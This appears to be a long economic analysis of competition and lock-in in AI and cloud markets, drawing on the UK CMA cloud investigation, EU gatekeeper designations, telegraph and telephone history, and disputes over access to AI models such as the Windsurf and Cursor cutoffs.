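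The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Much of OpenAI's spending goes on models it hasn't released yet, so the loss doesn't show that each answer costs more than the customer pays for it. Goldstein and Salib believe that losses in the industry come mainly from investment in research and growth. But if a company has to make the same investment every year to stay in business, the expense isn't temporary.

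American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares Nvidia to the merchants who sold picks and shovels in a gold rush, who made steady profits while many of the miners lost everything. Profits tend to be larger in the more concentrated layers, but not always. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, yet its net income was less than a third of its sales in 2025. It sells to a few very large chipmakers, who can bargain hard because ASML needs them as much as they need it. Nvidia has many more customers, and for several years most of them have wanted more chips than it could supply.

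Some of Nvidia's revenue also depends on money that Nvidia provides. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) describes Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. As long as investors cover developers' losses, customers get cheaper tokens and Nvidia gets more orders. If investors stopped, developers would have to raise prices or buy fewer chips, and chip suppliers' high profits would fall along with developers' losses.

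These figures fit reasonably well with the case that operators gain, at least for the big cloud companies. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that these companies can absorb losses while they wait for larger returns. The figures also fit the case that customers gain, since suppliers at the model layer, where competition is strongest, are losing money on a scale that very few industries have ever matched.

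### What a crash would do

AI has many suppliers now, but that could be temporary. Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash like those that hit the railways.

American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. In the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The Panic of 1873 then ruined many of the companies. Kshirsagar recounts that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, and J.P. Morgan's syndicate had assembled the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines. Ownership also consolidated after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, when Level 3 bought the assets of several failed competitors and Verizon absorbed what was left of WorldCom.

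Seven equal groups that together held two-thirds of the track would have contributed only about 635 to the concentration index, so the national railway market would have looked competitive by today's standard. But a farmer with only one line nearby had no other railway to use. Similarly, a ministry that has built its work around one operator may have little practical choice, even in a market with nine.

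A crash would hurt some AI companies much more than others. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta can pay for data centres out of profits from shopping, software and advertising, although they have also begun to borrow heavily. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in late October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that keeps the debt off its balance sheet. OpenAI, CoreWeave and many smaller companies need outsiders to keep lending or investing. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the new cloud companies would find it very hard to make a profit, and that there would be consolidation.

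Merger rules might not stop the largest cloud companies from buying the smaller ones. US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points and leaves either a total above 1,800 or a company with more than 30% of the market. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If AWS, with 26%, bought a cloud company with 2%, the index would rise by 104 points to about 1,450, and AWS would have 28%. The agencies would not presume harm, because the total and AWS's share would both be below the limits. If the three leaders absorbed every other cloud company in proportion to their present size, the index would reach about 3,500. The agencies can consider a series of purchases together. But American law is more lenient when the company for sale is about to fail and has no other suitable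 buyer, which is likely to be common in a crash.

Railway track from the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s, and much of the fibre that telecommunications companies laid in the 1990s is still in use. Kshirsagar fears that an AI crash would leave much less behind, because he puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. No newcomer could build a strong business on a failed company's old chips while the big cloud companies ran new ones.

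He may be too pessimistic about the chips. Cloud companies still rent out chip models that are several years old, and a chip that is too slow for training can still summarise letters well. The buildings and their grid connections last much longer than the chips, and when a new connection takes years, they could be the most valuable part of a bankrupt data centre. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. Such a cloud would soon need new chips, but it would already have the power supply that a newcomer has to wait for.

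Open-weight models would also survive. A crash would probably make chips cheaper to rent for a while, so running those models could cost customers less than ever. Funding for new open-weight models would be much harder to find. Customers who were satisfied with existing models could benefit considerably from a crash, but those who needed the best model each year would have to buy it from the remaining developers.

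## Whether customers can leave: the evidence from cloud computing

Cloud computing offers the best evidence on whether switching costs keep customers with one supplier. Businesses have rented computers from AWS for twenty years, and British investigators have used the biggest cloud companies' records to measure how many customers leave.

### What a switching cost is worth to an operator

Suppose a rival offers an equally good service for $20 a month. Moving to it would cost the customer $240 in engineers' time, testing and fees, and the customer expects to need the service for another 24 months. Spread over that time, the move costs $10 a month, so the customer gains nothing by leaving until its present operator charges more than $30. In general:

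highest price = rival's price + (switching cost ÷ months of use)

This is an upper limit. An operator that has to offer everyone the same price may charge less, because $30 would put off new customers, who can choose the rival without paying to switch.

How long a customer will use the service matters as much as the switching cost. A customer that needs it for only one more year would put up with paying $40 more. AI models overtake one another every few months, which gives customers more reasons to switch but less time to earn back the cost of each switch. The benefits ministry pays about $2,167 a month for its summaries and would have to spend $6,000 to switch. If it expects a rival's advantage to last two years, its current operator can charge $250 a month more than the rival, or about 12% of the present bill. If it expects the advantage to last six months, the operator can charge $1,000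 a month more, or 46%.

A customer that expects this can bargain before it signs. An operator that expects to collect an extra $10 a month for 24 months can afford to give a new customer $240 of free service, and competition for the contract may force it to. The customer then pays $480 over two years, the same as if it could leave freely. Economists call this pattern "bargains then rip-offs". It does little harm to customers who can predict their needs, but much more to those whose needs change after they sign.

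### What the British investigators found

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud business from October 2023 to July 2025 and concluded that competition was not working well. According to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), customers in Britain spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic services such as processing and storage across Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%.

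To measure switching, the CMA asked AWS, Microsoft and Google for their customers' names and spending. According to the CMA's *Appendix H*, it looked for complete moves among the three companies from 2020 to 2022, using data on customers that spent more than $1,000 a year. Fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. At a steady 1% a year, about 90 out of 100 customers would still be with their original provider after ten years.

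That count leaves out customers who switched to a smaller cloud company, returned to their own machines, or moved only one system. It also doesn't show whether the customers who stayed were stuck or happy, and customers did tell the CMA that the cloud companies offered quality and innovation.

Two other findings make it less convincing that customers stay because they are happy. Many customers thought the costs of moving outweighed the benefits. And for a number of years, Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. If customers could leave easily, rivals would normally undercut such profitable companies until their returns fell. But big cloud companies have lower average costs than small ones, so switching costs may explain only part of the profit.

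Using several clouds was more common than switching, especially among large customers, but even they generally spent most of their cloud budgets with one provider. The CMA's *Appendix I* treats its estimates of this as approximate. A company that runs its email on Azure and everything else on AWS uses two clouds, but that doesn't make it much easier to leave either.

The decision's figure of about £500 million a year in customer overpayments is an illustration, not an estimate. The CMA assumed that prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market and worked out what that would cost customers on £10.5 billion of spending. Assuming 1% instead would give about £100 million. The CMA actually observed that some prices had risen and others had fallen.

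### The cost of taking data out

An egress fee is a charge for moving data out of a cloud provider's systems. If a hospital stored 500 terabytes of scans and the fee were 8 cents a gigabyte (an invented price), it would pay $40,000 to move them elsewhere. The CMA found that these fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data.

Cloud companies usually let customers move data in for free. Several told the CMA that the same equipment generally carries data in both directions, although Microsoft said that sending data over the public internet adds connection costs (CMA, *Appendix Q*). The cost of moving data therefore seems to explain only part of the fee for moving it out.

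The EU's Data Act limited switching charges to cost from January 2024 and bans them from 12 January 2027. Google, AWS and Microsoft announced free-switching programmes within about nine weeks of the law coming into force. The CMA's *Appendix N* describes the conditions they attached. Customers had to apply and finish moving within 60 days. AWS gave enough credit to send a customer's stored data once, but a customer that runs its old and new systems side by side during a move may have to send some of it twice. If the hospital had to send everything twice, it would still pay $40,000. Microsoft gave credit only to customers who were leaving Azure completely, and only after they had cancelled all their subscriptions. No programme covered customers who wanted to keep using two clouds.

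Hogg and Bulla (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, think the attention to these fees is misplaced. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, they call abolishing the fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to tackle the way big cloud companies bundle products.

The hospital's case shows why they may be right. Its appointment system might keep records in a database that only AWS sells and check staff identities through AWS's log-in service. Neither moves with the data, so engineers would have to find the nearest equivalents on Azure, learn how they behave, and rewrite the software to use them. The CMA also heard about delays when data passes between clouds and about staff whose skills don't transfer. If rebuilding the system costs $400,000, abolishing the $40,000 fee cuts the total cost of switching by only 9%.

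### Microsoft's software on other companies' clouds

Many organisations need Microsoft programs such as Windows Server and SQL Server whichever cloud provider they use, so AWS and Google have to buy licences from Microsoft to compete with its cloud. According to Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft was able to weaken its rivals through these licences, that it had an incentive to do so, and that competition had suffered.

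The CMA's *Appendix T* compares what each Azure customer spent on Microsoft licences with what those licences would have cost Microsoft at the prices it charges AWS and Google. For some products, AWS and Google could pay more wholesale than some Azure customers paid retail. In most cases, customers also couldn't take licences they already had to AWS or Google.

If Microsoft charged AWS $60 a month for a licence and sold the same licence to an Azure customer for $50, AWS would have to make its computing $10 a month cheaper than Microsoft's to match the total price. Unlike a switching cost, this surcharge recurs every month. If the rival in the first example had to add $10 a month for Microsoft software, the most the present operator could charge would rise from $30 to $40. Even a customer that could move for nothing would pay up to $30 a month to stay, however long it planned to remain. A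 ban on egress fees does not remove this surcharge.

### Discounts, credits and AI

The CMA also cleared committed-spend agreements and cloud credits, though both appear to lock customers in. Under a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a certain amount over a period in return for a discount. The CMA found that rivals could compete profitably against these agreements in their current form. Cloud credits give customers free use initially, and smaller providers may be unable to match them. The CMA judged that credits weren't harming competition yet, but might if they grew. Credits are the bargain in "bargains then rip-offs", so banning them could leave customers facing the later high prices without the initial savings.

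The CMA also found that AI had not materially changed competition between clouds. Few customers rented AI chips, and most of those were model developers. AI features had only a limited influence on which cloud other customers chose. The CMA expected both demand for models and their influence on that choice to grow. Its evidence is now well over a year old, and the European Commission has since concluded that large investments in AI strengthen the leading clouds' position.

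ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) calls the cloud market "dynamic, and thriving". ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies, but the rapid growth of newcomers such as CoreWeave lends that description some support. That growth shows that new work can go to new suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a hospital that moved to AWS ten years ago can leave.

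### Promises in Britain, rules in Europe

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA set rules for how they run their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the board decided to work with voluntary changes instead.

The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what Microsoft and AWS offered. Both would write free switching into British contracts, allow 180 days for it (Microsoft had allowed 60 and AWS 90), and include customers who move only one service. They would charge customers using two clouds at once no more than it costs to move data between them. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing.

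In October the CMA reviewed the results. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped their switching fees and started linking data centres, beginning with Google's. Connections between AWS and Azure were further behind. They were due in the summer under the March plan, but Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) still described them as a public preview in mid-October.

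The CMA now wants staff log-ins to be easier to manage across clouds. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA began collecting evidence in November on log-ins and on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs packaged software on any large cloud. Both are more closely tied to the expensive part of switching clouds than egress fees are. The CMA plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a formal investigation.

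Microsoft's licensing is now part of a separate case. On 16 October the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, server software and databases. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. If it designates Microsoft, the CMA plans to look early at licence terms for rival clouds and at whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

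An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) supported the case and pointed out that some Microsoft licences include free access to Copilot Chat. A rival then has to persuade an office to pay for a similar product when the office already has one at no extra charge. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and says that all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with other companies' products.

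On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The Commission's main reasons, given in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, were that the two are the EU's largest cloud providers, that they have led the market for nearly two decades, and that their proprietary features make it hard for businesses to switch.

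A company normally becomes a gatekeeper by passing certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, so the Commission used its power to designate companies after an investigation. According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, the companies have six months to comply, must let customers move data out continuously, and must not restrict switching between software services on their clouds. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. But few of the law's other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the industry's problems.

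*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge its designation as a cloud gatekeeper in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google. AWS had already argued that designation risked deterring investment and innovation in Europe, according to a headline linked in *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026).

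Microsoft's objection is partly right. The Commission has a reasonable case for starting with the two leaders, because Google is much smaller in Europe. But a customer who has built a system around Google's proprietary features is just as stuck as an Azure customer, and the designation does nothing for that Google customer.

Comparing Britain with the EU over the next few years might show whether binding rules work better than voluntary promises. The comparison will be imperfect because Microsoft has promised to apply in Britain any technical standards it adopts under the EU's Data Act, and AWS has made a similar commitment.

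### The Microsoft outage

Kirkwood recounts a global Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools, policing and industry. Switching rates don't measure the kind of dependence it exposed. A hospital that could leave Microsoft over two years still couldn't leave during a three-day failure, even with 180 days of free data transfer.

The best protection is a second system already running somewhere else, with recent copies of the data and staff who know how to use it. Keeping those copies recent requires sending data between clouds all the time. The cheaper rates for customers who use two clouds may therefore help hospitals more than free switching, which gets more attention.

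More competition alone wouldn't have been enough. A hospital that had moved everything from Microsoft to AWS would have escaped this outage but would have been exposed to AWS's own outage in October 2025.

### Are models easier to leave than clouds?

The ministry's software sends text to a model and gets text back. Many operators accept requests in much the same format, so changing models may require only a new address, key and model name. There is no archive to move. Amazon sells a gateway that can route a customer's requests to models from different companies. The main task left is checking that the new summaries are as good as the old ones.

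Usage records suggest that many customers do move between AI models. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models. New models gained most of their users within weeks, and applications commonly used several models at once. Some new models mainly took users from rivals, while others mainly brought in new demand.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) added data from Microsoft Azure. The leading models and developers changed often, and no model led in every kind of work. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. But in the short run, a 10% price cut raised use by only slightly more than 10%. If customers regarded models as interchangeable, a cut that size should have raised use much more. Either the models differ in ways that ability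 tests don't measure, or many customers don't bother to switch.

*State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, followed groups of users who had started with a model in the same month. Even some of the most loyal groups kept only about 40% of their users after five months, though some of those who left had probably just moved to the same developer's next model.

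The mix of models used on OpenRouter has also changed greatly. Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that closed models handled about 80% of its tokens, despite costing around six times as much as open ones. By July 2026, according to Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models alone accounted for about two-thirds of the activity. New users may account for much of this change, but it would be unlikely if most work were locked in.

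Businesses with long contracts probably switch less than OpenRouter's users do. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of teams building on language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. The 11% switching rate is still far higher than the rate the CMA found among cloud customers, although a survey of AI builders and a count of customer records aren't directly comparable.

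Changes in market share, such as OpenAI's fall from 50% to 27% of business spending on models, can exaggerate how much customers switch. Suppose OpenAI began with 50 of 100 customers, and the market then grew to 500. With a 27% share it would have 135 customers, and all of the original 50 could still be among them. The figures do show that new customers were free to choose another provider.

### Memory, permissions and set-up

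Customers can also leave a model without leaving their cloud provider. A bank that buys Anthropic's Claude through AWS can switch to another developer's model there and remain an AWS customer, without moving its data or changing its log-ins and billing.

Agents, AI systems that carry out work over many steps, are likely to be harder to replace than a summariser. A company has to connect them to its databases, decide what each may read or change, and write instructions for unusual cases. The agents may also store notes about past work, such as which clauses a law firm's client always rejects. Another model can read these notes if the company keeps them as ordinary text, but the company has to rebuild them if they are stored in an operator's system that doesn't allow exports.

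The same goes for customised models. Some operators let customers train a closed model further on their own examples, but the operator keeps the resulting parameters. A customer who leaves can take the examples and pay someone else to repeat the training.

Operators have reasons to make some of this portable, since each wants its rivals' customers. Anthropic lets users import what another company's chatbot has remembered about them. AWS and Microsoft have adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. With a shared standard, the law firm can connect a new agent to its document store without rebuilding the connection.

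But two models can behave differently even with identical instructions and connections, so the customer still has to test the replacement. A customer with thirty agents that work separately needs thirty sets of tests. If every agent can hand work to every other, there are also 435 pairs that might go wrong. Few offices would need to check all of them, but the cost of switching could easily grow faster than the number of agents.

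### Could coding agents do the moving?

AI might also reduce lock-in, because much of the cost of leaving a cloud comes from rewriting software. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the effort of switching clouds or using several "at least to a degree".

That caution seems right. Suppose half of the $240 switching cost in the first example is for rewriting software, and an agent does this for a fifth of the price. The switching cost falls to $144, and the most the operator can charge falls from $30 to $26. Even if the rewriting became free, the limit would be $25, because the customer would still have to pay for testing, security approval and retraining. Agents can help with testing too, but they can't sign a new contract, approve their own security arrangements, or change the price of a Microsoft licence.

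Cloud companies also have more reason to help customers join than leave. The migration agent that Microsoft released in November 2025 mainly moves systems from customers' own machines to Azure, though the CMA expects tools of this kind to support moves between clouds in future. AWS has released a tool that helps coding assistants write AWS access rules. It saves customers work, but they would have to replace those rules if they left. Cheaper programming may also lead companies to build much more software on features specific to one cloud, giving them more to move if they switch.

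The CMA's switching figures can't settle whether coding agents make it easier for customers to leave, because they stop in 2022, before those agents were much use. Repeating the count for 2026 and 2027 would be a good test. If the need to rewrite software kept customers from switching, the share that switch should rise well above 1% a year. If it hardly changes, the likelier explanations are licences, approvals and customers who are content to stay.

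## Whether the owner of a network controls the trade that runs on it: telegraph, telephone and AI models

A customer that can't switch suppliers may overpay, but a legal-software firm has more reason to worry that its supplier will take over its business. An influential school of economists thought this worry was usually misplaced, because even a monopolist gains nothing by shutting out its customers.

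### The one-monopoly-profit argument

In an invented example, people pay $100 to have a contract drafted, and only one operator has a model good enough for the job. Running the model costs the operator $10 a contract, and the remaining work, such as software, checking and sales, costs $20. If the operator does everything itself, it keeps $100 − $10 − $20, or $70. If it instead sells access to a firm that does the remaining work, it can charge $80. The firm spends another $20, sells the contract for $100 and just covers its costs, including a normal return for its investors. The operator still keeps $80 − $10, or $70.

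If the firm is better at the remaining work and can do it for $15, the operator can charge $85 for access and earn $75. Shutting the firm out would then cost the operator $5 a contract, so it should want skilful customers.

The firm stays in business, but the owner takes everything the firm earns above its costs. An owner that can charge $80 for something that costs it $10 has a great deal of power, even if it excludes no one.

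Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago developed the argument in the 1950s, and it influenced American thinking about tying (making customers take one product to get another). *The Failed Resurrection of the Single Monopoly Profit Theory* (Elhauge, 2010) calls it an impossibility theorem. The argument proves that a monopolist can't gain from tying under certain conditions, so it doesn't rule out such gains in markets where those conditions fail.

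One condition is that the owner can charge what it likes for the input. If a regulator caps the price of access at $15, the owner earns only $5 by selling it, and competition among drafting firms would push the price of a contract down to about $35. But if the owner can refuse to supply those firms and sell contracts itself at an uncapped price, it can still charge $100 and earn $70. The cap therefore gives the owner an incentive to exclude the firms, since it would earn $65 more per contract by doing so.

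Another condition is that the firm remains a customer. At $70 a contract and one contract a year, the operator would earn $350 over five years. But suppose the firm learns enough in two years to build its own model, and competition then cuts the operator's profit to $10 a year. The five-year total falls to $170. If the operator had refused to supply the firm and done the remaining work itself, less skilfully and at a cost of $30 instead of $20, it would have earned $60 a year, or $300 in total. Refusing would earn it $10 a year less for the first two years, but $50 a year more after that.

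If the argument is right, network owners should mostly leave their customers alone, except where someone limits the owners' prices or a customer threatens the network.

### Western Union and the news

*Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004) describes how Congress spent a generation arguing over two allied monopolies, Western Union and the Associated Press (AP), which contemporaries called "a double-headed monopoly". Western Union controlled more than 90% of the American telegraph business by 1866. The AP, a group of newspaper associations, collected news and sent it to members by telegraph.

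Under an 1867 deal, the Associated Press (AP) got exclusive access to Western Union and promised never to "encourage or support" a competing telegraph company (Lasar, 2011). Newspapers that took AP news agreed to take no other news service, and no new paper could join without the support of existing members in its region. In 1874 a Senate investigation concluded that Western Union had bound the AP to oppose rival telegraphs, then cited the newspapers' silence as proof that nobody wanted a change.

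In 1869 the San Francisco Herald sent a young journalist, Henry George, to New York to apply for membership of the Associated Press (AP). *Life of Henry George*, a biography by his son, recounts that the AP refused and that George set up his own news bureau in his father's coal office in Philadelphia. He put the news into cipher to save on telegraph charges and sent it over Western Union's line, the only one to San Francisco. His service was better than the AP's. The AP's Californian papers complained, and Western Union banned the cipher and stopped accepting his news from Philadelphia. George moved to New York and continued the service from there. Western Union then, at short notice, raised the Herald's rates and cut the AP's. By May the Herald had only a minimal news service.

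Western Union seems to have given up money to do this. George wrote that the new arrangement would bring the company $40,000 a year from the AP, less than it had been getting. Western Union's president, William Orton, told him that the AP had pressed for the change and threatened to end its arrangement with Western Union. George was not a neutral witness, but his account makes commercial sense. The AP's newspapers were valuable customers who could have supported a rival telegraph company, so Western Union had reason to give up a small customer to keep them loyal. This is close to the second exception, although the Herald itself was not going to build a telegraph.

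Unequal charges lasted much longer than the Herald's bureau. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Call Publishing Company* (1901), a Nebraska newspaper had sued over its telegraph charges, while a local rival also received AP dispatches over Western Union's lines. The newspaper won ten years after suing. Congress clearly defined telegraph companies as common carriers in 1910, but that didn't end exclusive deals meant to keep out other telegraph companies. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935) reported a federal finding that Western Union still had exclusive contracts with 1,316 hotels and 225 clubs.

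The AP's exclusions helped a rival agency grow. The AP let members keep local competitors out, so excluded newspapers needed another source of news, and the publisher E. W. Scripps founded the United Press in 1907 to supply one. Le (2024), in *Network Competition and Exclusive Contracts*, used both agencies' archives to model what would have happened if the AP's local exclusivity had been illegal from the start. In this model, the United Press would have had 30% fewer members in 1920 and 40% fewer in 1924, and would probably have closed. The AP kept the policy because it was a cooperative, and each member cared more about keeping competitors out of its own city than about the rise of a rival agency.

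The United Press survived as a rival, but this was only a modest check on the AP. In 1908 readers valued an AP subscription more than one and a half times as much as a United Press one, and the United Press depended on a subsidy from Scripps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust’s Formative Era* reports that AP papers still had 96% of morning newspaper circulation in 1942. In 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down AP members' power to block competitors, after 45 years of local exclusivity under the AP founded in 1900.

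### Bell and the independents

Hostility to Western Union and the AP helped create the telephone industry. According to Revolutions in Communication's *The first wire services*, reformers who disliked the two monopolies financed Alexander Graham Bell's research. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder 2011) describes an 1879 contract that left telegraphs to Western Union and telephones to Bell. Others in turn accused the Bell System, later run by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), of exclusion.

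After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies sprang up. Bell generally refused to connect its network to those that competed with it. In a town with 600 Bell telephones and 400 independent ones, a Bell subscriber could call 599 others and an independent subscriber only 399. A shop that wanted to take calls from customers on both networks had to rent two telephones. Independents also lacked access to Bell's long-distance lines and couldn't easily build their own.

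Even so, the independents grew from almost nothing to about three million telephones by 1907, roughly as many as Bell had. They did especially well in small towns and farming districts that Bell had neglected. The refusal may have spurred construction, since each side had to sign up subscribers before the other did. Their growth is the best evidence in the telephone record against the idea that a network's owner can shut out competitors. But a local company could then string its own wires fairly cheaply, and the independents never built a long-distance network to match Bell's.

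After refusing for nearly twenty years, AT&T agreed in December 1913 to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, under the threat of an antitrust case. The agreement didn't require AT&T to connect competing local exchanges, and mergers later removed most of the competition. By the 1930s its Bell System had about four-fifths of the country's telephones.

### A plastic cup, a radio link and a long-distance rival

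Bell also banned customers from attaching anything to its telephones that it hadn't supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear a call. Its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948. The FCC sided with Bell in 1955, but an appeals court overruled it the next year, saying that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and harmed nobody else.

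Bell read the ruling narrowly. In 1959 Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, which let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. Bell told its customers that they couldn't use it. The FCC struck down the ban in 1968. AT&T then made customers rent a protective device from it before they could connect another company's equipment electrically. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards, and anyone could sell equipment that met them.

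Bell said that bad equipment could damage the network or injure its engineers. Some electrical devices did pose that risk, but a cup was very unlikely to. The bans also fit the first exception. Regulators limited what Bell could earn from telephone service, but they found it harder to supervise equipment sales by its subsidiary, Western Electric, which made most of the equipment. Keeping out other manufacturers protected those sales.

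Bell's long fight with MCI was over the network itself. MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis for businesses that wanted private lines. The FCC approved it in 1969, and service began in 1972. But MCI needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers' offices, and in 1973 Bell refused to provide some of the connections. The FCC ordered it to supply them in 1974. The two companies then fought over whether MCI could offer ordinary long-distance calls, until the courts decided in MCI's favour in 1978.

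AT&T complained that MCI was taking only the profitable routes. Bell charged similar rates for similar distances across the country, so busy routes helped to pay for quiet ones, and a newcomer could undercut it on the busy routes without serving the others. This was a real problem with how regulators set prices, but it didn't entitle Bell to decide for itself whether MCI's customers could connect. A jury awarded MCI $1.8 billion in 1980, though a second trial on damages reduced this to about $113 million in 1985. By then the breakup of the Bell System had separated the local wires from AT&T's long-distance business.

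MCI survived because it could raise money and hire lawyers for more than a decade. A small firm with the same legal rights might have gone bankrupt long before it won.

### How rarely broadband companies block anything

Broadband companies could also block services that competed with theirs. In 2005 Madison River, a telephone company based in North Carolina, blocked internet calls made through Vonage, whose service competed with ordinary telephone calls. Vonage complained to the FCC, and within weeks Madison River agreed to stop and paid $15,000.

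Comcast interfered with BitTorrent, a system people use to share large files, including video. Its equipment sent forged messages that made users' computers end their uploads. Reporters confirmed this in October 2007 by trying to share a copy of the Bible. Comcast said it was managing congestion, but the FCC found in 2008 that the interference wasn't limited to congested times or places. The FCC also noted that online video competed with Comcast's cable television. Comcast changed its methods by the end of that year. A court ruled in 2010 that the FCC had lacked the authority to punish it, but Comcast didn't go back to its old methods.

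These two cases recur in American debates because there are few others like them. Lasar quotes an opponent who called net neutrality, the rule that broadband companies must treat all traffic alike, a "solution to a problem that hasn't happened yet". The FCC's repeal of its rules took effect in 2018, and no wave of blocking followed. That supports the one-monopoly-profit argument fairly well, since people pay more for a connection that gives them everything they want. It isn't a clean test, because California and other states passed their own rules and blocking a popular website would have risked new ones.

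A broadband company can also make money from a service without blocking it. In early 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection after months of poor video quality for Comcast's customers. The quality then improved, though the companies disagreed about who had caused the congestion. This payment looks more like the $80 charge than exclusion.

### Cutting off Windsurf and Cursor

At least one AI operator has cut a company's access to its models partly because of the company's ties to a rival. Windsurf, a start-up, sold a programming tool that let customers use Anthropic's Claude and other models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, Windsurf's chief executive said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of the start-up's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice (DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*).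 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that computing capacity was short (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)).

The shortage explains why Anthropic might have had to turn a customer away, but not why it chose Windsurf. The American Bazaar reported that three similar tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone publicly knew. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude Sonnet 4 with their own Anthropic accounts, so Anthropic could still charge them while Windsurf lost its role as intermediary. The OpenAI deal fell through in July, and Cognition,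 the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead. Anthropic restored access after about six weeks.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It cites earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies, including one by xAI that Musk had admitted under oath. It also says that more capable models made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used them.

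OpenAI never carried out the threat. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the company extended the deadline and then announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, got the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how others could use its models' output. OpenAI could therefore address its stated concern without cutting off Cursor's users, although SpaceX might not have accepted those protections without the threat.

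The two start-ups had very different bargaining positions. Cursor's contract had a long notice period, and its owner had its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observed that the cut-off would hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, before Cursor belonged to a model developer. It also notes that European switching rules protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier drops them.

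Anthropic also kept supplying Cursor, even though SpaceX, like OpenAI, competes with Anthropic. The market-research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic wanted access to SpaceX's computing capacity. If so, a company gets better treatment from its supplier when it can offer something the supplier needs besides money, which most customers cannot.

### Rules against building a rival

The leading developers' terms forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models. OpenAI says that xAI has similar terms. A competitor can ask a strong model millions of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a method called distillation. The competitor then gets part of the benefit of the developer's research without paying for it. If anyone could do this freely, developers would have less reason to fund research.

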